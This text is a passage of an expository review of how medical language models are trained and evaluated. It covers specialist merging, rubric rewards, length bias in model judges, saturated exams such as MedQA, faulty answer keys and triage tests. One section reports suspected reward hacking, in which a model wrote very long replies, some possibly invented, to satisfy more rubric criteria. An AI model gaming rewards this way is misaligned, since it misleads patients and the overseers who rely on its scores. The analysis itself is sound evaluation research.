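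The conversation specialist went through three stages of training. It first learned to imitate 50,000 replies from another model, Kimi-K3, which was instructed to identify missing information, ask focused questions about it and check whether the user's request rested on a mistake. This stage also included some MedMCQA questions to protect the specialist's exam skill. In the second stage, the specialist trained on 10,000 conversations, with rewards based on rubrics that Kimi-K3 had written in advance. The third stage used 2,000 conversations, with rubrics that a model rewrote during training to fit the specialist's current replies. The specialist's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 22.95 to 30.50 after the first stage, to 42.97 after the second and to 46.04 after the third. Rubric rewards accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

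The team then merged the specialists by training a fresh copy of the starting model, the student, to learn what each specialist had learned. The student writes a response, and the specialist for that kind of task provides a training signal for every token. The signal depends on how much more probable the token is under the specialist than under a reference model, which is the version of Gemma not yet trained to follow instructions.

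For example, suppose the student is choosing the first word of its reply to the woman with the burning. It gives "Could" (as in "Could you be pregnant?") a probability of 0.20 and "Drink" 0.80. The conversation specialist gives "Could" 0.30, and the reference model gives it 0.05. For "Drink", they give 0.10 and 0.20.

- signal for "Could" = ln(0.30 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.79
- signal for "Drink" = ln(0.10 ÷ 0.20) ≈ −0.69
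- average signal, weighted by the student's probabilities = 0.2 × 1.79 + 0.8 × (−0.69) ≈ −0.20
- advantage of "Could" ≈ 1.79 + 0.20 = 1.99
- advantage of "Drink" ≈ −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49

Training therefore makes the student more likely to open with the question. The method discards any signal that would move the student's probabilities away from the specialist's. The merged model runs without the specialists after training.

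The team made two merged models. One replies directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first, which the team calls thinking mode. The thinking version had no specialist for open-ended questions. The table compares each merged model with the starting model.

| Test | Direct reply: before | Direct reply: after | Thinking: before | Thinking: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 22.95 | 41.87 | 23.80 | 51.48 |
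| HealthBench Professional | 37.92 | 50.20 | 41.97 | 59.18 |
| MedXpertQA (text questions) | 53.86 | 56.32 | 58.62 | 58.64 |
| MedQA | 93.08 | 94.38 | 94.41 | 94.38 |

In thinking mode, the HealthBench Hard score more than doubled while the MedQA score stayed at about 94.4%. Scores in this mode also changed by less than 0.3 points on two other multiple-choice tests, one of published clinical cases and one of specialist board questions. A developer who tracked only these exam scores would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

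Conversation improved more in awareness of the user's context and in completeness than in medical accuracy. For the directly replying model, the rubric score for context awareness rose from 8.95 to 36.22, completeness from 21.41 to 45.79, and accuracy from 34.90 to 43.98, while the score for communication quality fell slightly. This pattern fits the training material, in which users often withheld information and the replies the model learned to imitate asked for it.

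### What a negative recovery means

The KMed team also tried the simpler method of training one model on all four kinds of task together. To compare it with merging, they calculated how much of the best specialist's gain each method recovered:

recovery = (new model's score − starting model's score) ÷ (best specialist's score − starting model's score).

On HealthBench Hard, the starting model scored 22.95, the best specialist 46.04 and the mixed model 43.57, so the mixed model recovered 89% of the specialist's gain (20.62 ÷ 23.09). On MedXpertQA, the starting model scored 53.86 and the best specialist 56.63, but the mixed model scored only about 50.58, or 3.3 points below the starting model. Its recovery was therefore −118% (−3.28 ÷ 2.77), a large percentage because the specialist had gained so little.

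The loss also seems to have occurred before the mixed training. The team started the mixed model from the conversation specialist's first stage, after it had imitated the 50,000 replies. That version already scored 5.61 points below the original model on MedXpertQA, even though the imitation stage included exam questions, and the mixed training recovered 2.33 of those points. The merged model started from the original model, so the comparison does not show that merging is generally better than mixing.

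When the team repeated the work with another starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, mixed training raised five of the six scores and lowered the sixth, MedXpertQA, by 0.9 points. The merged version scored higher on all six.

The merged model that replied directly recovered 57% of the specialist's gain on HealthBench Professional, while the mixed model recovered 94%. The merged model kept its exam scores but lost about eight points on clinicians' requests.

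The four specialists could have provided a more direct test of transfer. The multiple-choice specialist began as a capable conversational model and trained only on exam questions, so its HealthBench scores would show whether such training helps or harms a model that already converses well. The KMed team does not report those scores and gives only the highest score among the four specialists on each test.

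### Exam losses after conversation training

Zhu and colleagues trained two models on 5,166 open-ended prompts, about nine in ten of them medical, using rubric rewards and no imitation stage. Three language models independently proposed criteria for each prompt, and the researchers kept only the criteria that all three supported. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, improved greatly on HealthBench Hard but lost almost five points on MedXpertQA. The smaller model, with four billion parameters, lost no accuracy on MedXpertQA.

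| Test | 32B: before | 32B: after | 4B: before | 4B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 9.46 | 33.17 | 6.30 | 38.98 |
| MedXpertQA (text questions) | 22.41 | 17.55 | 16.57 | 16.98 |
| MedMCQA | 69.04 | 68.59 | 57.52 | 59.12 |
| PubMedQA | 71.60 | 74.40 | 76.40 | 71.80 |

MedXpertQA has well over 2,000 text questions, so the larger model's loss is too big to be explained by chance in which questions were included. But the loss comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different result. The small model lost accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, while the large model gained accuracy on it. If conversation training simply displaced exam knowledge, both models should have lost accuracy on the same tests.

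The small model's results also depended on the training method. Zhu and colleagues trained another copy with the same prompts and the same scoring of criteria, but used the judge's choices between tied replies differently. That copy reached only 17.47 on HealthBench Hard and fell on all five medical exams, including a drop from 16.57 to 11.92 on MedXpertQA. It lost more exam skill than the first copy and gained less in conversation, so a trade-off between the two does not explain its exam losses.

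Losses of this kind also don't show that exam training harms conversation. Conversation training might lower a model's exam scores by making it wordier or less likely to commit to one option, even if exam training does conversation no harm. The KMed team's mixed model is some evidence against such harm. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 30.50 to 43.57 during the mixed stage, when it trained on exam questions, diagnoses and conversations together. The conversation specialist scored somewhat higher, at 46.04, but all of its training was on conversation.

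### Training on exam questions and grading the conversation

Chen and colleagues tested the missing direction. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a model not yet trained to follow instructions, and assembled 20,000 training tasks. Half were difficult multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, where the model received a reward for choosing the right option. The other half were open-ended requests that GPT-5 Chat had written from published case reports, each with a rubric of up to eight criteria.

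They then compared training on the multiple-choice reward alone, the rubric reward alone, and both together. With the multiple-choice reward alone, the model did well on exams but improved only slightly in open-ended replies. The rubric reward alone had the opposite effect. Training on both gave balanced results and beat the rubric reward alone on open-ended replies.

This is evidence of weak transfer from exams to conversation, with no sign of harm. But the starting model scored only 22.1 on the full HealthBench and 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, so it had almost no skill to lose, and learning to answer a question at all could account for a slight improvement. A model that already asks good questions might respond differently to training on thousands of exam questions that never reward asking. The KMed team's multiple-choice specialist could have shown whether it does.

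The advantage of the combination is more surprising. Exam questions may exercise medical knowledge that the model then uses in its replies. The combined version may also have benefited from more training material. If the rubric-only version used just the rubric half of the 20,000 tasks, it trained on fewer medical problems.

The same researchers also looked for a better way to train a model, the student, using replies from a stronger one. Their method adds a stronger model's reply to the training group only when it gets a higher reward than all of the student's replies. As the student improves, fewer of these outside replies qualify, and training relies more on the student's own. All the versions in the next table were trained on both kinds of task. The last row is the developer's general-purpose version of the same base model, for comparison.

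| Version | HealthBench (full) | HealthBench Hard | Medbullets exam questions | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 22.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| Trained without outside replies | 59.8 | 25.2 | 48.1 | 20.0 |
| Trained with outside replies from DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.2 | 44.5 | 65.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, general-purpose | 45.9 | 10.9 | 56.6 | 18.8 |

Training improved every measure compared with the base model. Compared with the general-purpose version, the model trained without outside replies was much better at conversation but scored 8.5 points lower on Medbullets, a set of five-option exam questions. Whether the experiment shows a trade-off therefore depends on which of these two models is used as the baseline. The model trained with outside replies beat the general-purpose version on all four measures.

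Chen and colleagues then trained larger models on 30,000 multiple-choice questions and 40,000 rubric tasks. Their 27-billion-parameter model started from Qwen3.8-27B, which the KMed team also used. Its score rose from 30.6 to 49.4 on HealthBench Hard and from 40.8 to 48.1 on MedXpertQA. A single model can thus improve at both conversation and exam questions in one training run. They trained no exam-only model at this size, so the experiment does not show how much the exam questions contributed to the improvement in conversation.

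In these experiments, exam scores fell most clearly when a model was trained only on open-ended prompts or was trained to imitate many conversational replies. Joint training with rewards for both kinds of task mostly avoided these drops. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, but the pattern suggests that the trade-off comes from particular training methods and can be avoided.

### Learning from whole consultations

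A rubric reward usually covers one reply. In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on whole consultations with a simulated patient, played by a second language model that was given a clinical case. The Qwen3 model had to ask questions until it reached a diagnosis or ran out of turns.

After every turn, a judge scored the model on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy, empathy, and the information its questions gathered. The reward was normally a weighted sum of the eight scores. But it was −1 if the safety score fell below a threshold, and otherwise −0.75 if the model failed on reasoning or accuracy, so a model couldn't make up for dangerous advice with a kind tone. At the end of the consultation, the model earned 1 for the right diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly right one and 0 for a wrong one.

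The model's HealthBench score rose from 25.13 to 36.29. Its exam scores rose too, from 63.5% to 83.5% on MedQA and from 70% to 85% on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. Lai and colleagues conclude that the training improved the model's decision-making as well as its conversation.

The exam gain may be smaller than it looks. In the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger general model, scored 20.5% on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, so the scoring program probably failed to read many of its answers. If Qwen3 had similar trouble before training, part of its 20-point rise on MedQA could come from putting answers in a form the program recognised. Still, nothing in these results suggests that learning to consult made the model worse at exams.

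The setting in which a model earns a reward can also matter. When Lai and colleagues removed the turn-by-turn scores and kept the reward for the final diagnosis, the model still reached 32.61 on HealthBench, well above its starting score. Rewarding a correct diagnosis is similar to rewarding a correct exam answer, but in a consultation the model has to obtain the facts first, so asking useful questions helps it earn the reward. The model could also look up successful moments from earlier consultations, which may account for some of the improvement.

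On MAQuE, a separate test with simulated patients, the fully trained model's diagnostic accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and its empathy score rose from 43.2 to 93.8. Its score for how much its questions covered rose only from 33.5 to 38.5. Coverage matters more than empathy for the woman who doesn't think to mention her pregnancy, because the model has to ask about it.

### Long replies and model judges

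Rubrics tend to favour long replies. A criterion with a positive weight can only add to the score, so a reply that mentions more things is likely to meet more criteria. HealthBench Professional comes with a correction for this, which the KMed team also applied to HealthBench Hard:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000).

For HealthBench Hard, *c* is 0.0000784, so a reply of 4,100 characters (roughly 700 words) loses about 0.165, or 16.5 points on the usual scale. The directly replying KMed model's replies averaged about that length. The adjustment lowered its score from 41.87 to 25.25 and the starting model's from 22.95 to 18.50. The gain from training shrank from 18.9 points to 6.8 on this test, and from 12.3 to 8.9 on HealthBench Professional. The team gives no adjusted scores for the thinking version, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 23.80 to 51.48 would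 remain.

The way the judge combines the criteria can make this much worse. For the thinking version of the conversation specialist, the KMed team tried scoring each criterion separately and asking the judge for one overall rating with the rubric in view. Separate scoring gave the higher score on HealthBench Hard, 56.19 against 50.50, but the replies had grown to about twice the length. After the length adjustment, separate scoring fell to 3.82 and the overall rating to 31.94. The team chose the overall rating, explaining that a judge giving one rating stops raising it once further details no longer matter, whereas separate scoring keeps rewarding each additional criterion.

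Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Without a penalty for wrong statements, their small model earned higher rewards in training but did worse on the medical tests and wrote very long replies. They suspect reward hacking, because a longer reply can touch on more criteria even if some of what it adds is invented. The penalty shortened the replies, but those from the final version still averaged about 4,500 tokens, or more than 3,000 words, near the end of training. A separate penalty for length began only at 6,144 tokens.

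A patient has to find the advice in a reply before she can follow it, and a rubric score with no length penalty doesn't account for that effort. Deducting a fixed amount per character accounts for it only crudely, since some long replies are worth reading and a short one can leave out an important warning.

The gains can remain after the adjustment. The 27-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-3 scored 71.4 on the official version of HealthBench Professional, which includes the adjustment, while its starting model scored 33.3.

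The judges add uncertainty because they are also language models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 35.64 on HealthBench Hard when the KMed team tested it with GPT-5-mini as judge, and 30.6 when Chen and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 as judge. Other settings may also have differed, but with a five-point gap for the same model, small differences between reports are meaningless. In training, the KMed team used the original Gemma model to judge replies from its own trained copies, which may share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues trained with a small judge that had learned from GPT-4.1's grades, then used GPT-4.1 itself to grade HealthBench Hard. Some of their gain on that test could come from learning to give answers that GPT-4.1 scores highly. This is less of a concern for their HealthBench Professional result, which was graded by a different model, GPT-5.4.

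None of these teams measured its model's gains with real patients. The users in the training conversations were mostly simulated, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated users poorly predicted how real people fared. The people who did take part had limited roles. Zhu and colleagues had two medical experts assess the rubric criteria for 17 questions, but not the model's replies. Lai and colleagues asked two physicians to rate the clinical skill of their model, Doctor-R1, and five people without medical training to compare its conversations with those of other models. The five preferred Doctor-R1 for clarity and empathy, but they were reading consultations rather than describing their own symptoms and deciding what to do about them.

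## What near-perfect exam scores can and cannot show

Leading models have scored about 96% on MedQA for two years. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) reports a 2024 score of 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and the best three of the newer models that the KMed team compared in 2026 scored between 96.3% and 96.6%. Scores had risen quickly until 2024. Google's Flan-PaLM was the first model to exceed the commonly quoted pass mark, with 67.6%, and Google's later Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5%. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) then reported 91.1% for Med-Gemini. MedQA is now saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them.

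### Three questions apart

The KMed team ran nine general-purpose models on the same tests as its own. These are the scores in thinking mode.

| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA (text questions) | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.54 | 71.27 | 23.14 | 49.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.41 | 59.51 | 36.14 | 66.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.33 | 62.29 | 42.26 | 69.20 |
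| GLM-5.2 | 95.21 | 51.42 | 23.23 | 46.34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95.11 | 51.11 | 29.19 | 52.90 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 94.81 | 48.11 | 34.25 | 50.30 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 94.41 | 58.62 | 23.80 | 41.97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.27 | 43.95 | 35.64 | 46.90 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 92.33 | 38.57 | 28.46 | 51.80 |

The top three models are 0.21 points apart on MedQA. The test has 1,273 questions, so that is about three questions. To judge whether such a gap means anything, treat the 1,273 questions as a sample from all the similar questions that someone could have written. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right,

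standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 1,273) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 points.

A different set of 1,273 questions would therefore typically move each score by about half a point, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the three models. Using the same questions for every model makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not enough to tell the models apart. If two models each missed 20 questions that the other got right, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √40 ÷ 1,273, or about half a point. The KMed team averaged ten runs per model, which reduces the random variation in a model's responses but not the variation due to which questions are on the test.

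*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exam. No two models' scores differed significantly.

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 19 points apart on HealthBench Hard, which has 1,000 conversations. If the scores of individual replies had a standard deviation of 40 points (a guess), the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the gap would be far too large to be explained by which conversations happened to be chosen.

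The choice of judge (here GPT-5-mini) and the length of the replies could still account for part of it. Length can change the ranking. Without thinking mode, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same on HealthBench Hard, at 38.59 and 38.29. After adjustment for length, they scored 41.21 and 31.97, because Claude's replies averaged over a thousand characters more. The team gives no adjusted scores for thinking mode or for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

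However, a larger comparison found a similar result for Gemini. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical tasks whose answers a program can check, many of them multiple-choice. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an earlier version, came first on these tasks, but on open-ended tasks it came eighth of the 12 models tested, behind a medical model with only 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini was again one of the judges, but it usually shared the judging with a second model.

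A harder exam can separate the top models again, at least for a while. In May 2026, Warner and colleagues described MedXpertQA as largely unsolved, with an average score of about 24% across their models. Gemini 3.1 Pro now scores 71% on it, nine points ahead of the next model, but has the lowest HealthBench Hard score of the nine models.

### Faults in the questions

The last few points of a MedQA score also depend on whether the answer key is right. Alwakeel and colleagues found that most of the questions came from commercial websites, but later papers often describe them as official. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), for example, says the questions come from medical board exams.

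Saab and colleagues asked several clinicians to relabel MedQA independently. The clinicians judged 7.4% of the questions unfit for testing because they lacked key information, had a wrong answer key or had more than one plausible reading. Some of the training questions that the KMed team screened out relied on a missing image or heart tracing.

If the 7.4% figure holds for the 1,273 test questions, about 94 of them are unfit. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only about 44 questions. Even if all of those were unfit, it must have matched the key on at least about 50 others that clinicians thought had no sound answer. Some of these may be easy to guess, since the rest of a case can reveal what a missing heart tracing would have shown. The clinicians may also have been too strict. But a model could also match a faulty key because it had seen the question before, and then the extra points would not reflect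 medical knowledge.

The questions that models get wrong seem especially likely to be faulty. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) used 319 MedQA questions, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 had got 80% of them wrong according to the answer key. When clinicians answered the same questions, they agreed with the key only 51% to 59% of the time. That rate does not apply to MedQA as a whole, because the researchers picked hard questions. Many of the clinicians were also UK general practitioners answering questions from a US exam, so some of the disagreements were probably their own mistakes. Still, the best models' scores differ because of questions that some of them miss, and the key is least reliable on those questions.

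*From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 questions, from several sets, that all twelve of its models got wrong, and prints three of them. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't include. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer marked correct is to check the pulse. In the third, a typing error has corrupted the correct option. The models agreed on all three. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, and the researchers describe them only as needing review.

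A model may also score well because its training data included the test questions. MedQA has been public since 2020, and its questions were on websites before that, so training data taken from the web may contain some of them with their answers. Outsiders can rarely check this, because they cannot search the training data of most leading models.

One way to avoid testing a model on questions it has already seen is to use an exam written after the model came out. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) reports open models' results on the 2025 Spanish exam, which appeared after the models did, separately from their results on the 2018 to 2024 exams. But the 2025 exam supplied only 194 questions. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error is then nearly 3 percentage points, so this method would miss a small advantage from having seen the older exams. The exams may also differ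 in difficulty from year to year. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that researchers can regenerate whenever they need new questions.

### Taking away the right answer

Researchers can also change a familiar question and see whether the model still answers correctly. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. They then gave six models both versions and prompted them to reason step by step.

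All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. They argue that the lower scores suggest pattern matching.

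The altered question is harder, though, even for someone who reasons well. A candidate normally only has to decide which option is best, but to choose "None of the other answers", they have to be sure that every other option is wrong. Suppose that "None of the other answers" replaces nitrofurantoin in the question about the pregnant woman with a bladder infection. Ceftriaxone is still on the list, and doctors do give it to pregnant women with more serious urinary infections. A candidate who knows that nitrofurantoin is the usual drug might reasonably choose ceftriaxone, assuming that the examiner wanted the best remaining option. The clinician's check should have removed the worst of these cases, but "best treatment" questions often have a tolerable second choice.

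Bedi and colleagues tested no people, so their study does not show how much a doctor's score would have fallen. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), which made a similar change to general multiple-choice tests, describes parallel patterns in humans and language models. In that study, replacing the correct answers with "none of the above" cut accuracy from 63.2% to 28.5%, and further training on such questions raised it to 57.7%. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from a tendency to avoid that option, which training can change.

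In the study by Bedi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason this way partly through rule-based rewards for correct answers. Its result is weak evidence against the idea that such rewards make exam performance brittle, because the two models differ from the other four in many ways and their rewards did not come mainly from medical exams.

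Newer models still have difficulty when the right answer is missing. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tests two models, Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on MetaMedQA, a question set designed to check whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. The correct response to some questions is "None of the above", and to others it is "I don't know or cannot answer".

| Correct response | Number of questions | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
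|---|---|---|---|
| A medical answer on the list | 1,096 | 86.5% | 94.6% |
| "None of the above" | 115 | 53.9% | 73.9% |
| "I don't know or cannot answer" | 162 | 10.5% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol's first two scores come from different questions, not two versions of the same ones, so the 21-point difference between them is not directly comparable with the losses Bedi and colleagues measured. Some of the difference may be because one set of questions is harder.

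The last row covers a hundred unanswerable questions about an organ that does not exist. Jev gave a medical answer to 52 of them, but the models had no warning that some questions might have no answer. Earlier research on the same question set found that GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with an ordinary prompt, and for 44% to 52% when the prompt included a warning about them. Without a warning, models seem to answer as if every question has an answer, as an exam candidate would. Training with a multiple-choice reward would strengthen this tendency, because on an ordinary exam question a guess sometimes earns 1 and "I don't know" always earns 0. Patients' questions often lack the information needed to answer them, and come with no warning that it is missing.

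*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a more extreme result for GPT-6 Sol, from 70 written cases of joint and immune disease. In 18 cases, the correct diagnosis was not among the options. When the researchers added "None of the above", GPT-6 Sol never chose it, while the related GPT-6 Luna chose it four times. Eighteen cases are too few to conclude that GPT-6 Sol cannot recognise a missing diagnosis, because a model that did so 15% of the time would still miss all 18 about one time in twenty.

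GPT-6 Sol's confidence gave a better indication that something was wrong. When it had to choose from the original options, it was at least 90% confident in only one of the 18 cases without a correct option. It was that confident in 23 of the other 52 cases, and all 23 of those answers were correct. Its failure to choose "None of the above" therefore doesn't mean it was equally sure in both kinds of case. An exam score leaves out this information because it counts hesitant and confident answers the same way.

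A correct letter also doesn't show that the model rejected the other options for good reasons. In the Spanish exam study, models often chose the correct answer but gave a wrong reason for dismissing one of the alternatives. MedGemma-27B, a version of a Google model tuned for medicine, did this about as often as the general version. A language model judged the reasons, and it made mistakes. In one example, it marked a reason as wrong for three of the four models although a physician had given the same reason.

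### Whether the exam measures the right thing

Even with better questions and a sound answer key, it would still be unclear what a high score means. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem that psychologists have faced for decades. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure.

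1. Nobody can measure an ability such as diagnostic reasoning directly, as a thermometer measures temperature. Researchers infer it from a test score, so they need evidence that the score follows the ability.
2. Researchers treat a high MedQA score as evidence that a model has medical knowledge and can apply it.
3. For human candidates there is some support for this kind of inference. Examiners have refined licensing exams over decades of watching how people perform, and researchers have compared exam scores with doctors' later careers.
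4. There is no compelling reason to assume that the same link holds for language models.
5. Researchers should therefore test the link in models before relying on the score.

An exam score is weaker evidence of skill with patients for a language model than for a medical student. A student who knows which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy has usually also spent months on hospital wards, talking to patients. The exam doesn't test those conversations, but a pass is a fair sign that the student has had them. A language model can acquire the same knowledge without that experience.

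Alaa and colleagues also cite Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer (2025), who make a shorter argument against these benchmarks, that clinical practice bears little resemblance to the exams. But an exam could still predict performance in practice, just as a written driving test could predict who drives well despite bearing little resemblance to driving. Data are needed to establish whether it does.

Alaa and colleagues used records from a large academic medical centre to test whether exam knowledge carries over to patient cases. For each MedQA question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, such as nitrofurantoin, they found ten doctors' notes that listed the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". They tested models on both the questions and the patient cases, then calculated α, a model's accuracy on the cases that matched questions it had answered correctly. If exam knowledge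 carried over perfectly, α would be 1.

| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer on MedQA does little to predict a right answer on a similar patient. For GPT-4, α is almost the same as its accuracy on all the patient cases. For Orpomed, α is higher than that accuracy (0.38 against 0.24), so knowing the exam answer was of some use. But the models' ranking on MedQA was almost unrelated to their ranking on the patient cases (the rank correlation is about −0.04, where 1 would mean the same order). GPT-4 often gave no answer to the patient cases, which lowered its score, but leaving GPT-4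 out raises the correlation only to about 0.1.

Alaa and colleagues call this experiment a proof of concept, and it has clear limits. A doctor's plan may mention nitrofurantoin because the patient was already taking it, or another good doctor might have prescribed something else. Even an excellent physician would then have an α well below 1, and the researchers did not measure physicians' performance. The patient cases also came without answer options, which alone would lower accuracy. All seven models are now old, but the differences the experiment identified would also apply to newer ones. The notes contained many more medical details than the exam questions, many of them irrelevant, and MedQA had proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment.

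Exams can still reveal missing knowledge, even if passing them is not informative. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that the human exam serves this purpose, by checking that candidates have the minimum knowledge before they are allowed to practise. The medical model Shanzhi-M1 is an example of what an exam can reveal. Its developers report a score of 44.7 on HealthBench Hard, higher than Claude Opus 5's in the KMed team's comparison, although the judges and settings may have differed. When the KMed team gave Shanzhi-M1 the MedQA questions, it scored 75.4%, missing over 300 of them. Some of those misses may be answers in a form the scoring program could not read. But anyone thinking of offering the model to patients would want to know about the rest, which its conversation score does not reveal.

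A screen like this is most useful for small and specialised models, such as those a hospital might run on its own computers, because all the leading models pass it.

### How well exam scores predict clinical results

To study the link between exam scores and clinical performance, Kim and Yoon collected 702 evaluations of 85 language models from 168 published studies that each tested at least three models on a clinical task. They compared how the models ranked on each task with how they ranked on MedQA and other benchmarks, giving more weight to larger studies. MedQA had the highest average rank correlation with the clinical tasks, at 0.59. Medical benchmarks correlated more closely with one another, at 0.79 on average.

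The studies tested only 3.6 models per task on average. With three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5. An average of 0.59 could therefore mean that ranking models by MedQA score is often almost right, but it could also come from a mixture of perfect and badly wrong rankings.

The 0.59 correlation with "clinical" performance partly measures how well one exam predicts another, because two-thirds of the 702 evaluations were multiple-choice and 16% used board exam questions. MedQA's correlation was lower for studies that used written cases or patients' frequently asked questions than for those that used exam-style material. It was also clearly lower for communicating with patients, managing their care overall and extracting information from records. Kim and Yoon's estimates put GPT-4 at or near the top, often above doctors, while Alaa and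 colleagues found it sixth of seven models on hospital notes. Both results can be right because the tasks were so different.

Missing data are another weakness. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were unavailable, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the available scores. When they tested the method by hiding some known scores, its estimates were off by about 2 points on average. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing a model that scores 50% with one that scores 90%, but it is many times the gap between today's top models.

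Even if the 0.59 were exact, it would not help anyone choose between those leaders. Suppose six models score 45, 60, 75, 95, 96 and 97 on an exam, and 20, 35, 50, 62, 70 and 58 on a clinical task. The rank correlation across all six is 0.83, because the three models with the lowest exam scores also do worst on the clinical task. Among the top three it is −0.5. A model that lacks basic knowledge will fail at most things, so the exam separates weak models from strong ones. Among models that have this knowledge, clinical results depend on other abilities, and the small remaining differences in exam scores are mostly noise. Kim and Yoon's search ended in January 2025, when the models in published studies still varied widely in ability.

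The KMed team's nine models are a closer match to models with top exam scores. Their MedQA scores have a rank correlation of −0.02 with HealthBench Hard and 0.33 with HealthBench Professional. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and a moderate true correlation could produce a figure near zero by chance.

Saturation is not the whole explanation, because scores on a harder exam, MedXpertQA, also predict HealthBench scores poorly. The same nine models span 33 points on MedXpertQA, but the rank correlation is −0.07 with HealthBench Hard and 0.17 with HealthBench Professional. Gemma-4-31B-IT, for example, scores almost 15 points higher than Qwen3.8-27B on MedXpertQA but almost 12 points lower on HealthBench Hard.

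## Tests on written cases and simulated patients

Exams and conversation tests usually contain different medical problems, so a model may do worse in conversation because the problems there are harder. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the medical case the same and changing only how the model receives the facts or has to answer. No human user takes part in these experiments, so a difference in the results comes from the model or the test.

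Johri and colleagues introduced CRAFT-MD in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks* (2025). It makes the most direct comparison by turning exam cases into conversations. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues list it among several benchmarks that convert finished cases this way, and say that models did worse on them in conversation. CRAFT-MD was published at the start of 2025, so its results are for models from 2024 or earlier.

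When a written case becomes a conversation, the model gets the facts in pieces and in a patient's words, learns some of them only if it asks, and has to give useful advice before it knows everything. Experiments from 2026 do more to test these changes separately, and they use newer models.

### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

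Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants. The patient was a Black or white man or woman. In some variants, family or friends played down the symptoms, and in some, the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport. The researchers collected one response to each variant, 960 in all.

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide the right *disposition*, the level of care the person should seek. Half the vignettes had one right level, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring levels. The prompt, printed in the study's supplement, told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

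These are the results for the vignettes with one correct triage level. *Undertriage* means advising less urgent care than the case requires, and *overtriage* means advising more urgent care.

| Right level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
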